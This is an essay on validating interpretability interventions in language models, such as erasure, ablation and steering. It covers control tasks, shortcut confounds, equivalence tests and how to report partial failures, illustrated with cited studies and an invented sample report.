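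Similarity scores can stay high when meaning changes, even without a shared "not". *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a software guard meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changes its meaning. The guard raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions falls below 0.60. When an instruction to withhold a study drug became an instruction to administer it, the similarity was 0.96. The guard missed all 56 changes of meaning in the audit because every similarity was at least 0.83.

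### Erasing a distraction on purpose

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) put this effect to practical use in *The Medium Is Not the Message*. Embedding models represent whole documents as vectors for search and comparison. Texts from the same source often have similar vectors even when their topics differ, which makes it harder to group documents by topic. Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about the source or language from the vectors of ten embedding models.

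In one set of tests, an algorithm sorted newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders into 21 clusters. The score was purity, the extent to which each cluster contains a single topic. In another set, each search used the vector of one text to find that text's counterpart, such as a summary of the same court case in another language. The score was the share of searches in which the top result was correct. The table shows selected results in per cent.

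| Test | Model | Erased | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering bills and newspapers | GIST-small | source | 38.0 | 54.9 |
| Clustering all three sources | MiniLM | source | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| Clustering orders and newspapers | E5-small | source | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Matching US cases across two websites | E5-small | source | 39.8 | 75.2 |
| Matching Swiss cases, German and Italian | E5-large | language | 17.5 | 82.6 |
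| Matching Swiss cases, French and Italian | Nomic-v2 | language | 96.8 | 97.9 |

Scores in these tests rose for every model except one whose score was already perfect. In the matching tests, the gain tended to be larger when the main direction of variation accounted for more of the variance (correlation 0.79). In the German and French court summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost exactly. Erasure therefore seems to help most when the unwanted concept dominates the similarity scores.

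Fan and colleagues also checked for side effects on 16 other tests of search and similarity, using two models and erasers fitted either to the bills and newspapers or to the US court cases. No score changed by more than one point on a 100-point scale, except on one legal search test, where it rose from 19.7 to 21.8.

Those tests can at least detect severe damage, because completely removing the main direction of variation lowered MiniLM's score on one of them from 86.4 to 1.2. The size of this drop is puzzling, because the same kind of removal left MiniLM's accuracy at matching one set of US court cases unchanged at 23.1%. How the removal was applied to new texts may be partly responsible.

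In a specificity battery, gains like these on control tasks would be side effects, so a pass threshold should limit rises in score as well as falls. A rise on a target task shows that the score depended on the concept, but not that the model used the concept to solve the task.

### Better answers in the wrong language

Accuracy can also rise because the model has started doing a slightly different task. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that removing language-specific components in the middle layers and restoring them in higher layers improves models' reasoning in many languages. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school maths problems in eleven languages. It measured the percentage of responses with a correct answer, the percentage in the language of the problem, and the percentage that met both conditions.

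| Intervention in the middle layers | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
| Ten language directions, half removed | 65.8 | 80.6 | 53.8 |
| One language direction, fully removed | 64.5 | 99.3 | 64.2 |

The ten-direction version answered correctly most often, but it scored almost 9 points below the intact model when the response also had to be in the right language. The one-direction version gained 1.6 points on that joint measure, though some of the gain may be luck because this version was the best of 37 configurations.

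Punglia and colleagues produced a similar effect without any intervention by changing the prompt. They kept each problem in its original language but wrote the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average across nine other languages, while the share of responses in the right language fell by 95 points. The intervention may therefore have helped mainly by switching the model to a language in which it does maths better. The prompting result doesn't refute the 2025 results, which came from settings tuned for each language and included gains in both accuracy and use of the right language.

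### Pushing one answer label

An intervention may change which label a model prefers without changing how it reaches the answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. Steering at a late layer corrected all of them, with no side effects as long as they steered only on contradiction items.

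They then applied the same vector to entailment items that the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 items. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's score gave the same accuracy as steering. Control tasks such as trivia questions would not have exposed the problem, because "contradiction" is never a possible answer to them.

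However, the evidence on steering strength is inconsistent. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the contradictions without harming the entailment items. Yet their table shows 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Accuracy collapsed only at 1.5, the strength they chose. If the table is right, weaker steering would have corrected the contradictions without harming the entailment items. This could happen if the model already rated "entailment" lower for contradictions than for entailment items, but not low enough to change its answer.

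### A subspace for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, included a check on answer labels in a much larger battery. They looked for the smallest subspace of a layer's activations that lets a model keep doing a logic task after they delete everything else at that layer. The deletion replaces each activation h with

h′ = μ + U Uᵀ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over neutral text, and the columns of U are k directions of length 1, all at right angles. U Uᵀ keeps only the part of the activation that lies along those directions. An optimiser adjusts U to match the altered model's next-word probabilities on the logic prompts as closely as possible to those of the intact model. This does not require the correct answers to the prompts. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated the search for different values of k at 15 depths in each model.

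To ablate the subspace they had found, they used the same U in reverse:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ (h − μ)

Keeping only the subspace tests whether it is sufficient for the task, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary.

The logic task has 10,720 short arguments, such as "if A then B; B; therefore A", with everyday objects in place of the letters. The model should answer 1 if the argument is valid and 2 if it isn't. Half of the valid arguments and half of the invalid ones contain a negated rule, so a negated rule doesn't help predict the answer. Separate test sets use new objects, new ways of phrasing the rule, and invented words.

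Two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 were enough for Qwen3-8B to do the task, and one dimension at layer 21 was enough for Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, ablating these subspaces lowered accuracy on the three test sets from 97–99% to 50–51%, which is chance. The models kept most of their performance on factual questions, word recall, one-digit multiplication and a written version of the Stroop test, in which they had to name the ink colour of a colour word, and their predictions of ordinary text changed little. Keeping only the subspaces left logic accuracy at 96–99% but lowered accuracy on the control tasks to chance or below. Unequal difficulty can't easily explain this contrast, because accuracy on several control tasks also started at or near 100%.

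Only three of the factual questions' 59 sources test logic, so the questions could have missed a relevant effect, as MMLU did in the unlearning tests.

### What the labels reveal

Most of the control tasks also use 1 and 2 as answers, so Kean and Boix-Adsera checked whether the subspace carries the choice between those symbols. They asked the same two-option factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 and again with A and B. The intact models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points between the two formats.

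At the last Qwen layer tested, ablating the logic subspace lowered accuracy to 0% when the answer labels were 1 and 2, but did not lower it when they were A and B. The subspace at that layer evidently carries the answer format. A model that had only lost the relevant knowledge would guess and score about 50%. The score of 0% suggests the model stopped answering with 1 or 2, since any other reply counts as wrong. At the last Gemma layer tested, accuracy fell with both sets of labels, but more with 1 and 2.

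After the ablation at the middle layers, the models could still do control tasks with the answers 1 and 2, so the subspace there can't simply encode the choice between the two symbols. But the logic task always used 1 for "valid" and 2 for "invalid". A subspace of one or two dimensions could encode a verdict on the argument, but hardly the steps that lead to it. In Qwen, layer 22 also comes just after the point where a probe can read the argument's validity almost perfectly. The ablation may therefore remove the result of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. That would still be a specific effect, but it is weaker evidence for what Kean and Boix-Adsera call a "core machinery for logic".

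Results on a multi-step deduction task, modelled on the PrOntoQA dataset, support this caution. The model reads statements about invented categories and judges whether a named individual belongs to one of them. Both interventions affected performance, so the task seems to rely on the logic subspace and on something outside it. The deduction and logic tasks may share a verdict, but they also share an answer format, in which the model answers 1 if a claim holds and 2 if it doesn't. On the factual and recall questions, the model instead chooses which of two options is right.

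Another result points to the answer format. When Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only the logic subspace in Qwen, the model could make another yes-or-no judgement (whether a text was real English) from layer 26 on, but could do word recall only from layer 30. Repeating the logic task with 1 for "invalid" and 2 for "valid" would help separate the verdict from the format.

### Shortcuts

An earlier version of the deduction task could be solved without deduction. Every false claim named a category that the preceding statements never mentioned, so the rule "answer true if the word appears above" got all 800 items right. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one, in which the statements mention every category. Ablating the logic subspace spared word recall, so it would probably have spared the old deduction task too. The results would then have wrongly suggested that multi-step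 deduction doesn't depend on the subspace.

Kean and Boix-Adsera also call one control, a pattern-completion puzzle, uninterpretable for Qwen. The intact model scored 54%, where chance is 50%, so its score had little room to fall. Gemma scored 69% and had somewhat more room. Kean and Boix-Adsera excluded two-digit multiplication for the same reason, because Qwen scored 50% on it. That looks like a mistake, because the model has to produce the exact number. Guessing would score close to zero, so a score of 50% leaves plenty of room to detect damage.

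Probes can rely on shortcuts too. Unlike "Larry stopped the car", "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that Larry did something less direct than braking. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026) trained probes in DeBERTa, a BERT-like model, to tell these two kinds of sentence apart. The probes were 100% accurate at layers 4 to 11.

However, probes were also 87.5 to 97.5% accurate at telling the simple sentences from ones like "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have the same structure as the "caused" sentences but don't suggest indirect causation. Probes can score highly from sentence structure alone, so the perfect result is no evidence that DeBERTa represents indirect causation. A researcher who removed the probe's direction might remove the difference between simple and complex sentences instead. Control tasks made only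 of simple sentences might not reveal the error.

Butnaru and colleagues then compared similarities in 30 sets of three sentences. In 29 of them, the "caused" sentence was closer to a description of direct action, such as pressing the brake, than to one of indirect action, such as throwing an obstacle onto the road. They conclude that the model groups the sentences the wrong way round. But the average similarity was about 0.999, so each result depended on a tiny difference. In their example, the indirect description is also twice as long as either of the others, which may have affected the result.

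### Diagnostic tests

Researchers can easily change the labels on both the target and control tasks by swapping 1 and 2, replacing them with letters, or asking for the answer in words. If the intervention affects the concept, its effect should remain after these changes. At least one control task should also use the same labels as the target task and be one that the intact model does well, as in Yuan and Vlachos's test.

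*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check. The study injected concepts into a model's activations to see whether the model would report them. The injections might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so the study repeated them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise.

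A second scoring rule can reveal a similarity confound. For items like the shop example, the researcher could also ask the model whether each answer follows from the premise. If removing negation raises the cosine-similarity score but lowers the score based on the model's stated judgements, the rise comes from the scoring rule, and the model probably uses negation. For written answers, the second rule can add a requirement that the first ignores, such as the language of the response.

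Scoring simple shortcut rules by themselves is also useful. Examples are choosing the answer that contains "not", the longer answer, or the answer that shares the most words with the premise. This takes a few lines of code and doesn't require running a language model. On a two-option task, a rule that scores 10% is as much of a warning as one that scores 90%, because reversing it gives 90%.

Researchers should report results for each layer separately, because the same ablation can remove a verdict at one layer and an answer format at another. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment, averaging over all layers would have mixed these two effects.

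Finally, the researcher can count how often the concept occurs together with the right answer. Suppose that every premise in a 100-item test contains "not". The word appears in only the wrong answer in 50 items, in only the right answer in 30, and in both or neither in 20. A model that chose the answer with "not", and guessed on the last 20 items, would score 40%. If all 80 unbalanced items behaved like the two shop examples, removing negation would correct 50 of them and spoil 30, for a net gain of 20 points. Reporting the two groups separately would show both effects, and making the groups equal in size would cancel the net gain.

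Frias shows how much balance matters, using pairs of texts with the same or opposite meanings. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it in mostly new words. When the test pairs followed this pattern, every opposite pair scored as more similar than every matching pair in 13 of 18 combinations of model setting and task. Frias then balanced the set by including pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording for both matching and opposite meanings. On this set, the chance that a matching pair scored higher than an opposite one ranged from 44% to 82%, where guessing would give 50%. Each task had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording.

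Word counts can miss properties that vary with a concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probes for correctness often detect which answer the model finds more likely. They trained some probes on questions where the model strongly preferred the correct answer and others on questions where it strongly preferred a wrong one. On new questions, the first group chose correct answers more often than a baseline that uses the answers' average log probability, and the second group chose them less often than the baseline. A steering vector meant to favour correct answers also favoured wrong ones on questions where Gemma-3-4B already preferred the wrong answer.

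When a battery keeps only items the intact model answers correctly, as *RAVEL* generally does, the correct answer is always the one the model already ranks highest. An intervention that weakens the model's preference for its top answer, right or wrong, can then look like one that removes knowledge. Researchers can tell the two apart by also keeping some items the intact model gets wrong and reporting them separately.

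## Reporting partial failures

In Billa's battery on BERT, the intervention passed 8 of 11 specificity checks, and Billa reports that count with a short explanation of each failure. The explanations are more useful than the count, because very different results can produce the same count.

### Why a count says little

Suppose three of a battery's 11 checks cover target tasks, six cover control tasks and two cover the health of the activations. An erasure that does nothing passes all the control and health checks, so it scores 8 of 11. Another erasure removes the concept but also damages a related ability that three of the control tasks need, and it scores 8 of 11 too. A researcher should discard the first erasure but could learn a good deal from the second. Billa doesn't publish how the 11 checks divide, so readers can't tell how many an erasure with no effect would pass.

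The count also depends on the thresholds and on how results are combined across layers, even when the model, the erasure and the data stay the same. If Billa had set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.94 instead of 0.95, the failed health check would have passed, for a total of 9. Judging the negation inference task at layer 6 alone, instead of averaging over the deep layers, would probably have raised the total to 10. Counting the failed health check separately for each of BERT's 12 layers, three of which fail by Billa's account, would give 17 of 22.

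*Criterion I3* is part of Mechanistic Validity, an online guide for judging claims that a component of a network carries out a certain computation. The guide's *Design Principles* rule out giving a claim a single summary score, because two claims with equal scores can have quite different gaps in their evidence. The guide treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence.

### Passed, failed and inconclusive

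Reporting each check only as "passed" or "failed" is ambiguous, because "failed" can mean either that the researcher found damage or that the check could not have detected any. Calling the second case "inconclusive" removes the ambiguity.

For a control task, the researcher sets a margin in advance, such as 2 points in either direction, and calculates a confidence interval for the change in score. The check passes if the whole interval lies within the margin, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and is otherwise inconclusive. For a target task whose score must fall by at least 10 points, the check passes if every value in the interval meets that requirement, fails if none does, and is otherwise inconclusive.

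An unchanged score is also inconclusive, even if the interval is narrow, unless a positive control or similar evidence shows that the task can detect a change.

Billa's three failures look different under these rules:

| Check | Billa's verdict | Three-way verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap with "not" or "never" | Failed | Inconclusive | BERT started at 96.3%, and no positive control shows that the task would register a moderate loss |
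| Inference with negation | Failed | Inconclusive | The score started near chance, and removing negation can raise it for reasons unrelated to its use |
| Similarity of activations after erasing entailment | Failed | Failed at layer 3 | 0.941 is below the minimum; the values given for layers 5 and 7 are above it |

These verdicts are not Billa's, and there is a case for keeping his. Counting every missed prediction as a failure is simple and leaves an author no room to be lenient. Billa applied this rule even though it counted against his own result. Accuracy on the inference task was predicted to fall but rose on average over the deep layers, which a strict reader could fairly call a failure. The three-way scheme also doesn't improve the battery's record, since none of the failures becomes a full pass.

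The scheme may even make the record worse. If a failure is inconclusive because the task was too easy to show a loss, a pass on that task must be inconclusive too. Applying the third verdict only to failures would be using it as an excuse. The appendix gives no baselines or positive controls for the eight checks that passed, so some of them may also be inconclusive.

### Comparing the two falls directly

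A significant fall in the target score and a non-significant fall in the control score don't establish specificity, because the two falls may not differ significantly from each other. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) explains this common error. Suppose an ablation lowers the target score by 6 points and the control score by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The fall on the target is significant (p = 0.02) and the fall on the control is not (p = 0.11). But the two falls differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5 (p = 0.57), so the data provide almost no evidence that the ablation affected the tasks differently.

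"Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience" reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals for a specific mistake, which is concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference. The mistake was possible in 157 articles. Researchers made it at least once in 79 of these and tested the difference correctly in the other 78. In about a third of the 79, the missing test would clearly have supported the researchers' claim, and the rest did not give enough information to tell. In one invented example that closely resembles an ablation study, damage to one brain area significantly slows animals' escape from a water maze, damage to two neighbouring areas has no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that the first area has a specific role in spatial memory.

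The right quantity is a difference of differences:

D = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after)

If the two tasks use separate items, the standard error of D is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so two standard errors of 2.5 give about 3.5. If the tasks share items, or if many items come from the same template, the errors are correlated. The researcher can instead resample whole groups of related items many times and measure how much D varies.

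D should also be larger than it is for random interventions, as in Huang's test on GPT-2 small. A significant D shows only that the intervention reduced target performance more than control performance. If the target score falls by 24 points and the control score by 10, D is 14, even though the intervention clearly impaired the control task too.

### Showing that a control task held up

A non-significant change is not enough to show that an intervention left a control task intact, because a small test can miss real damage. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that this mistake is common in psychology. By August 2016, 108 articles in one journal had used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

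In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin and tries to reject that assumption. With a margin of 2 points, this takes two one-sided tests, one against a fall of at least 2 points and one against a rise of at least 2. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A control score can therefore fall significantly and still pass. For example, if a score falls by 1 point with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, the interval excludes zero, but the fall is smaller than the researcher had decided to worry about.

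The number of items limits how small a margin the battery can meet. The intact and altered models answer the same items, so only the items whose outcome changes affect the result. Suppose a control task has 200 items, and 10 go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The net change is zero, with a standard error of √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points. The 90% interval is plus or minus 1.645 times that, or 3.7 points. The interval includes a 3-point fall, so the task can't meet a 2-point margin. With 2,000 items and the same proportions, the interval is plus or minus 1.2 points and the task passes.

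The table gives the half-width of the interval, in points, when there is no net change.

| Control items | 5% of outcomes change | 10% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Treating the two runs as separate samples would waste information. For a task with 85% accuracy and 200 items, the interval would widen from 3.7 points to 5.9.

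Observing a net change of exactly zero is also lucky. With 2,000 items and 10% of outcomes changing, an intervention with no true net effect would still fail the test against the 2-point margin about one time in four, because the observed change would be too far from zero. By Lakens's formula, an 80% chance of passing requires about 2,140 items.

The share of outcomes that change is worth reporting separately from the overall score. An intervention that reverses a tenth of the answers on a control task has affected the model's behaviour on that task, even if gains and losses cancel. The share of outcomes changed by a random intervention gives a baseline.

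The margin needs to be justified. In medicine, where equivalence tests are routine, *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* covers 209 trial reports. Most (94%) defined a margin, but only a quarter justified it. One way to justify a battery's margin is to compare it with the size of the target effect. If the target score must fall by at least 10 points and the control margin is 2 points, general damage could account for at most about a fifth of the smallest passing effect, provided that the two tasks are equally sensitive to such damage.

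As a fallback, Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no such reason use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This suits a field where each participant is expensive. In a battery, it would give smaller tests wider margins, about 6.5 points for 200 items, even though running a model on more items usually costs little.

### Many checks at once

The more checks a battery has, the more likely one is to fail by chance. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 11 checks is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. A single failure is therefore unremarkable, but three or more would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. Neither figure applies directly to Billa's battery, because its false-alarm rates are unknown and checks on the same erasure in the same model are not independent.

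The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each failure, here a p-value below 0.05 / 11, or about 0.005. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real damage harder to detect, so it is a poor choice for control tasks that are there to detect damage.

Equivalence tests raise a different problem. A researcher who claims that an intervention spared five control tasks needs all five to pass, so extra tasks make a true claim harder to establish, though they don't make a false one more likely. With 2,000 items per task and 10% of outcomes changing, a harmless intervention passes any one task 76% of the time, but passes all five only 26% of the time if the tasks are independent. Raising the chance that all five pass to 80% takes about 3,350 items per task. A battery with many small control tasks will nearly always pass some and fail others, whatever the intervention did.

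### Published reporting standards

Three published proposals offer guidance, but their requirements differ. *Criterion I3* is the most concrete because it requires both scores and their ratio. However, it doesn't require an interval or the number of items. Its pass condition is a control effect of about zero, but it doesn't define how close to zero is enough.

The wider guide's minimum rule, in Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria*, requires a study to give the method and the value obtained for each criterion it satisfies. A study could follow that rule and leave out the values for every criterion it failed. The guide's format for conclusions, in *Verdict Anatomy*, partly closes this gap. A conclusion must name the component, the behaviour, the model and task, the strength of the evidence and the kind of description it supports. If the evidence is partial, the conclusion must also list the kinds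 of validity that the study did not address, so that later papers can't cite it as something stronger. The strength can be "underdetermined", when the evidence fits several mechanisms, or "disconfirmed". These labels describe a whole claim, and the guide has no such label for a single check that could not have detected anything.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reduce specificity to a formula:

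specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects| on the target and all controls

In the first invented effect matrix, removing negation changed the three scores by −24, −1 and −2, so its specificity is 24/27, or 0.89. The hub's changes were −38, −41 and −35, so its specificity is 0.33. The calculation uses absolute values so that a rise in a control score also counts as a side effect.

The formula would be misleading as the only number in a report, though. Its result depends on the number of controls. An intervention that lowers the target score by 20 points and every control score by 1 point has a specificity of 0.80 with five controls and 0.31 with 45. The formula also ignores the size of the effect, so a change of 0.3 points on the target and 0.1 on one control gives 0.75. It ignores the direction of the target effect too. If erasing negation raised a negation score by 6 points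 and left the control scores unchanged, as an average over layers might suggest, specificity would be a perfect 1.

In addition to using the formula, Barez and colleagues compare the ablation with ablations of random components of matched size. They ask researchers to define success beforehand and to discuss failures and unexplained behaviour. They also concede that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration. They do not provide a way to decide whether an unchanged control could have changed.

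Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose rules for reporting a paper's reasoning rather than its scores. Researchers would have to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would also list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For ablations guided by probes, the assumptions include that the concept sits in a small part of the activations and that the ablation removes all of it. Lin and Liu point out that an ablation may have no effect simply because the concept is spread more widely.

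Lin and Liu's main evidence that researchers need such a rule is that none of the 30 papers in their audit had a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one. A smaller audit that also searched the main text of ten papers found none either. This is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

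The proposal does not require a control task or a margin. Its list of assumptions does not explicitly include that the ablation removed nothing else. The closest entry is that changes in behaviour reflect the concept under test. A battery would fit naturally into the format as the test of that assumption, and the sentence on what happens if it fails would supply what *Criterion I3* and the formula lack.

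### Matching the claim to the result

Joshi and colleagues checked how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, and the rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere. The figure is rough, because a language model made the main annotations and seven models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was, but the patterns of overstatement are still useful. For example, an ablation supports "removing X lowers Y on these prompts" but not "X encodes Y" or "X is the circuit for Y", which imply that no other component plays the same role.

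When a battery shows the target effect but not specificity, researchers should claim only that effect. For example, they could write that removing the negation direction at layer 6 lowered accuracy on negated prompts by 12 points, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. The evidence would not support adding that the model uses that direction for negation. The claim should also include why specificity was not shown. Researchers could write "we could not establish whether other abilities suffered" if the controls were inconclusive, or "other abilities suffered too" if they failed.

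If one control fails, which one failed matters more than how many passed. Averaging would hide the failure, since four controls with no change and one with a 10-point drop average a 2-point drop, just within a 2-point margin. If removing negation harms sentiment, the likely reason is that the two concepts are correlated. The researcher can still claim that the removal spares grammatical number, but has to say that it affects negation and sentiment together. A failure on grammatical number would be harder to explain by correlation and would suggest broader damage.

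Mechanistic Validity distinguishes "specificity", which requires a control effect near zero, from "selectivity", which requires only that the effect on the target exceeds the effect on other tasks at the same strength. An ablation that lowers the target, negation, by 24 points and one control, sentiment, by 10 may be selective in this sense without being specific. A report can accurately say that the ablation affects negation more than sentiment, but not that it affects only negation.

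If the researcher had planned to treat layers separately, a failure at some layers limits the claim to the others. Billa's entailment erasure, for example, is suspect at layer 3, but the health check gives no reason to distrust it at layer 11. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results is riskier, because with 12 independent layers and a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 46% chance that at least one shows a significant drop when none is real. The report should therefore describe a drop at one layer, with no similar drop nearby, as a reason to test that layer again on new items.

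### Explanations after the fact

Billa's explanations for the three failures are all plausible, but a capable researcher can find a plausible explanation for almost any failure. If researchers attribute every failed check to a flaw in the check, no result can count against the hypothesis.

Calling a check inconclusive carries the same risk. Setting the criteria for an inconclusive check beforehand, and applying them to passes as well as failures, reduces this risk. An explanation proposed only after the result is known needs a further test that could show it to be wrong.

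Each of Billa's three explanations can be tested this way. If the gap-filling task was merely too easy, accuracy should drop clearly after the erasure on harder items that the intact model gets right about 85% of the time. If it doesn't, a ceiling effect was not the reason. If misleading similarities caused the gains on the inference task, the gains should vanish when "not" appears equally often in right and wrong answers. If the activations for joined sentences have less redundancy, erasing sentiment from them should also lower the cosine similarity more than erasing it from single sentences. A drop found only for entailment would count against that explanation.

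These follow-ups provide much stronger evidence if the researcher states the expected result first. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a strict version in which researchers register a falsifiable prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on models they had set aside. For a small battery, even a dated note with the prediction and the threshold would help. The researcher should also report every attempt. Someone who replaces a failed check three times, with a 5% chance of a false pass each time, has a 14% chance of getting a false pass.

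### A sample report

Everything in this example is invented, including the model's scores.

The researcher used LEACE to remove negation at layer 14 of an 8-billion-parameter model, after using separate items to choose the layer. A refitted linear probe for negation scored 51% (chance is 50%), but a nonlinear probe scored 71%, so some information about negation remained. Before running the battery, the researcher required the target task score to fall by at least 10 points, each control task score to change by at most 2 points, and perplexity on ordinary text to rise by at most 5%.

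| Task | Items | Before | After | Change in points (90% interval) | Outcomes changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (target) | 2,000 | 84.0% | 66.0% | −18.0 (−19.8 to −16.2) | 26% | Passed |
| Number agreement | 2,000 | 88.0% | 87.6% | −0.4 (−1.3 to +0.5) | 6% | Passed |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 86.0% | 81.5% | −4.5 (−5.8 to −3.2) | 12.5% | Failed |
| Agreement with an irrelevant "not" | 2,000 | 85.0% | 83.8% | −1.2 (−2.4 to 0.0) | 10% | Inconclusive |
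| General knowledge | 400 | 62.0% | 61.5% | −0.5 (−2.8 to +1.8) | 8% | Inconclusive |

Perplexity rose from 9.8 to 9.9, within its limit of 10.3. As a positive control, the researcher added mild noise to the activations, which raised perplexity to 10.6 and clearly lowered scores on the three larger control tasks by 3 to 4 points each. The general-knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, but the interval included zero, so that task was too small to detect mild damage.

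Removing any one of 100 variance-matched random directions lowered the negation score by at most 1.1 points. The intervention lowered the negation score by 13.5 points more than it lowered the sentiment score (90% interval 11.3 to 15.7).

The researcher claims that removing this direction lowers the model's accuracy on negated prompts more than removing a random direction does. Number agreement stays within 2 points of its original score. Removing the direction also harms performance on sentiment, though less than on negation. The battery does not show whether it harms general knowledge or the processing of sentences in which "not" is irrelevant. The researcher does not claim that the direction carries only negation, or that the model has no other representation of negation.

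The researcher attributes the sentiment failure to an overlap between negation and sentiment in sentences containing "not". If so, the score on a new set of 5,000 sentiment items without negation words should change by less than 2 points, and a larger fall would count against the explanation. The general knowledge test needs about 1,700 questions to have an 80% chance of meeting the margin if the removal does no harm. The task with an irrelevant "not" needs about 10,000 items, because its true score may have fallen by about a point.
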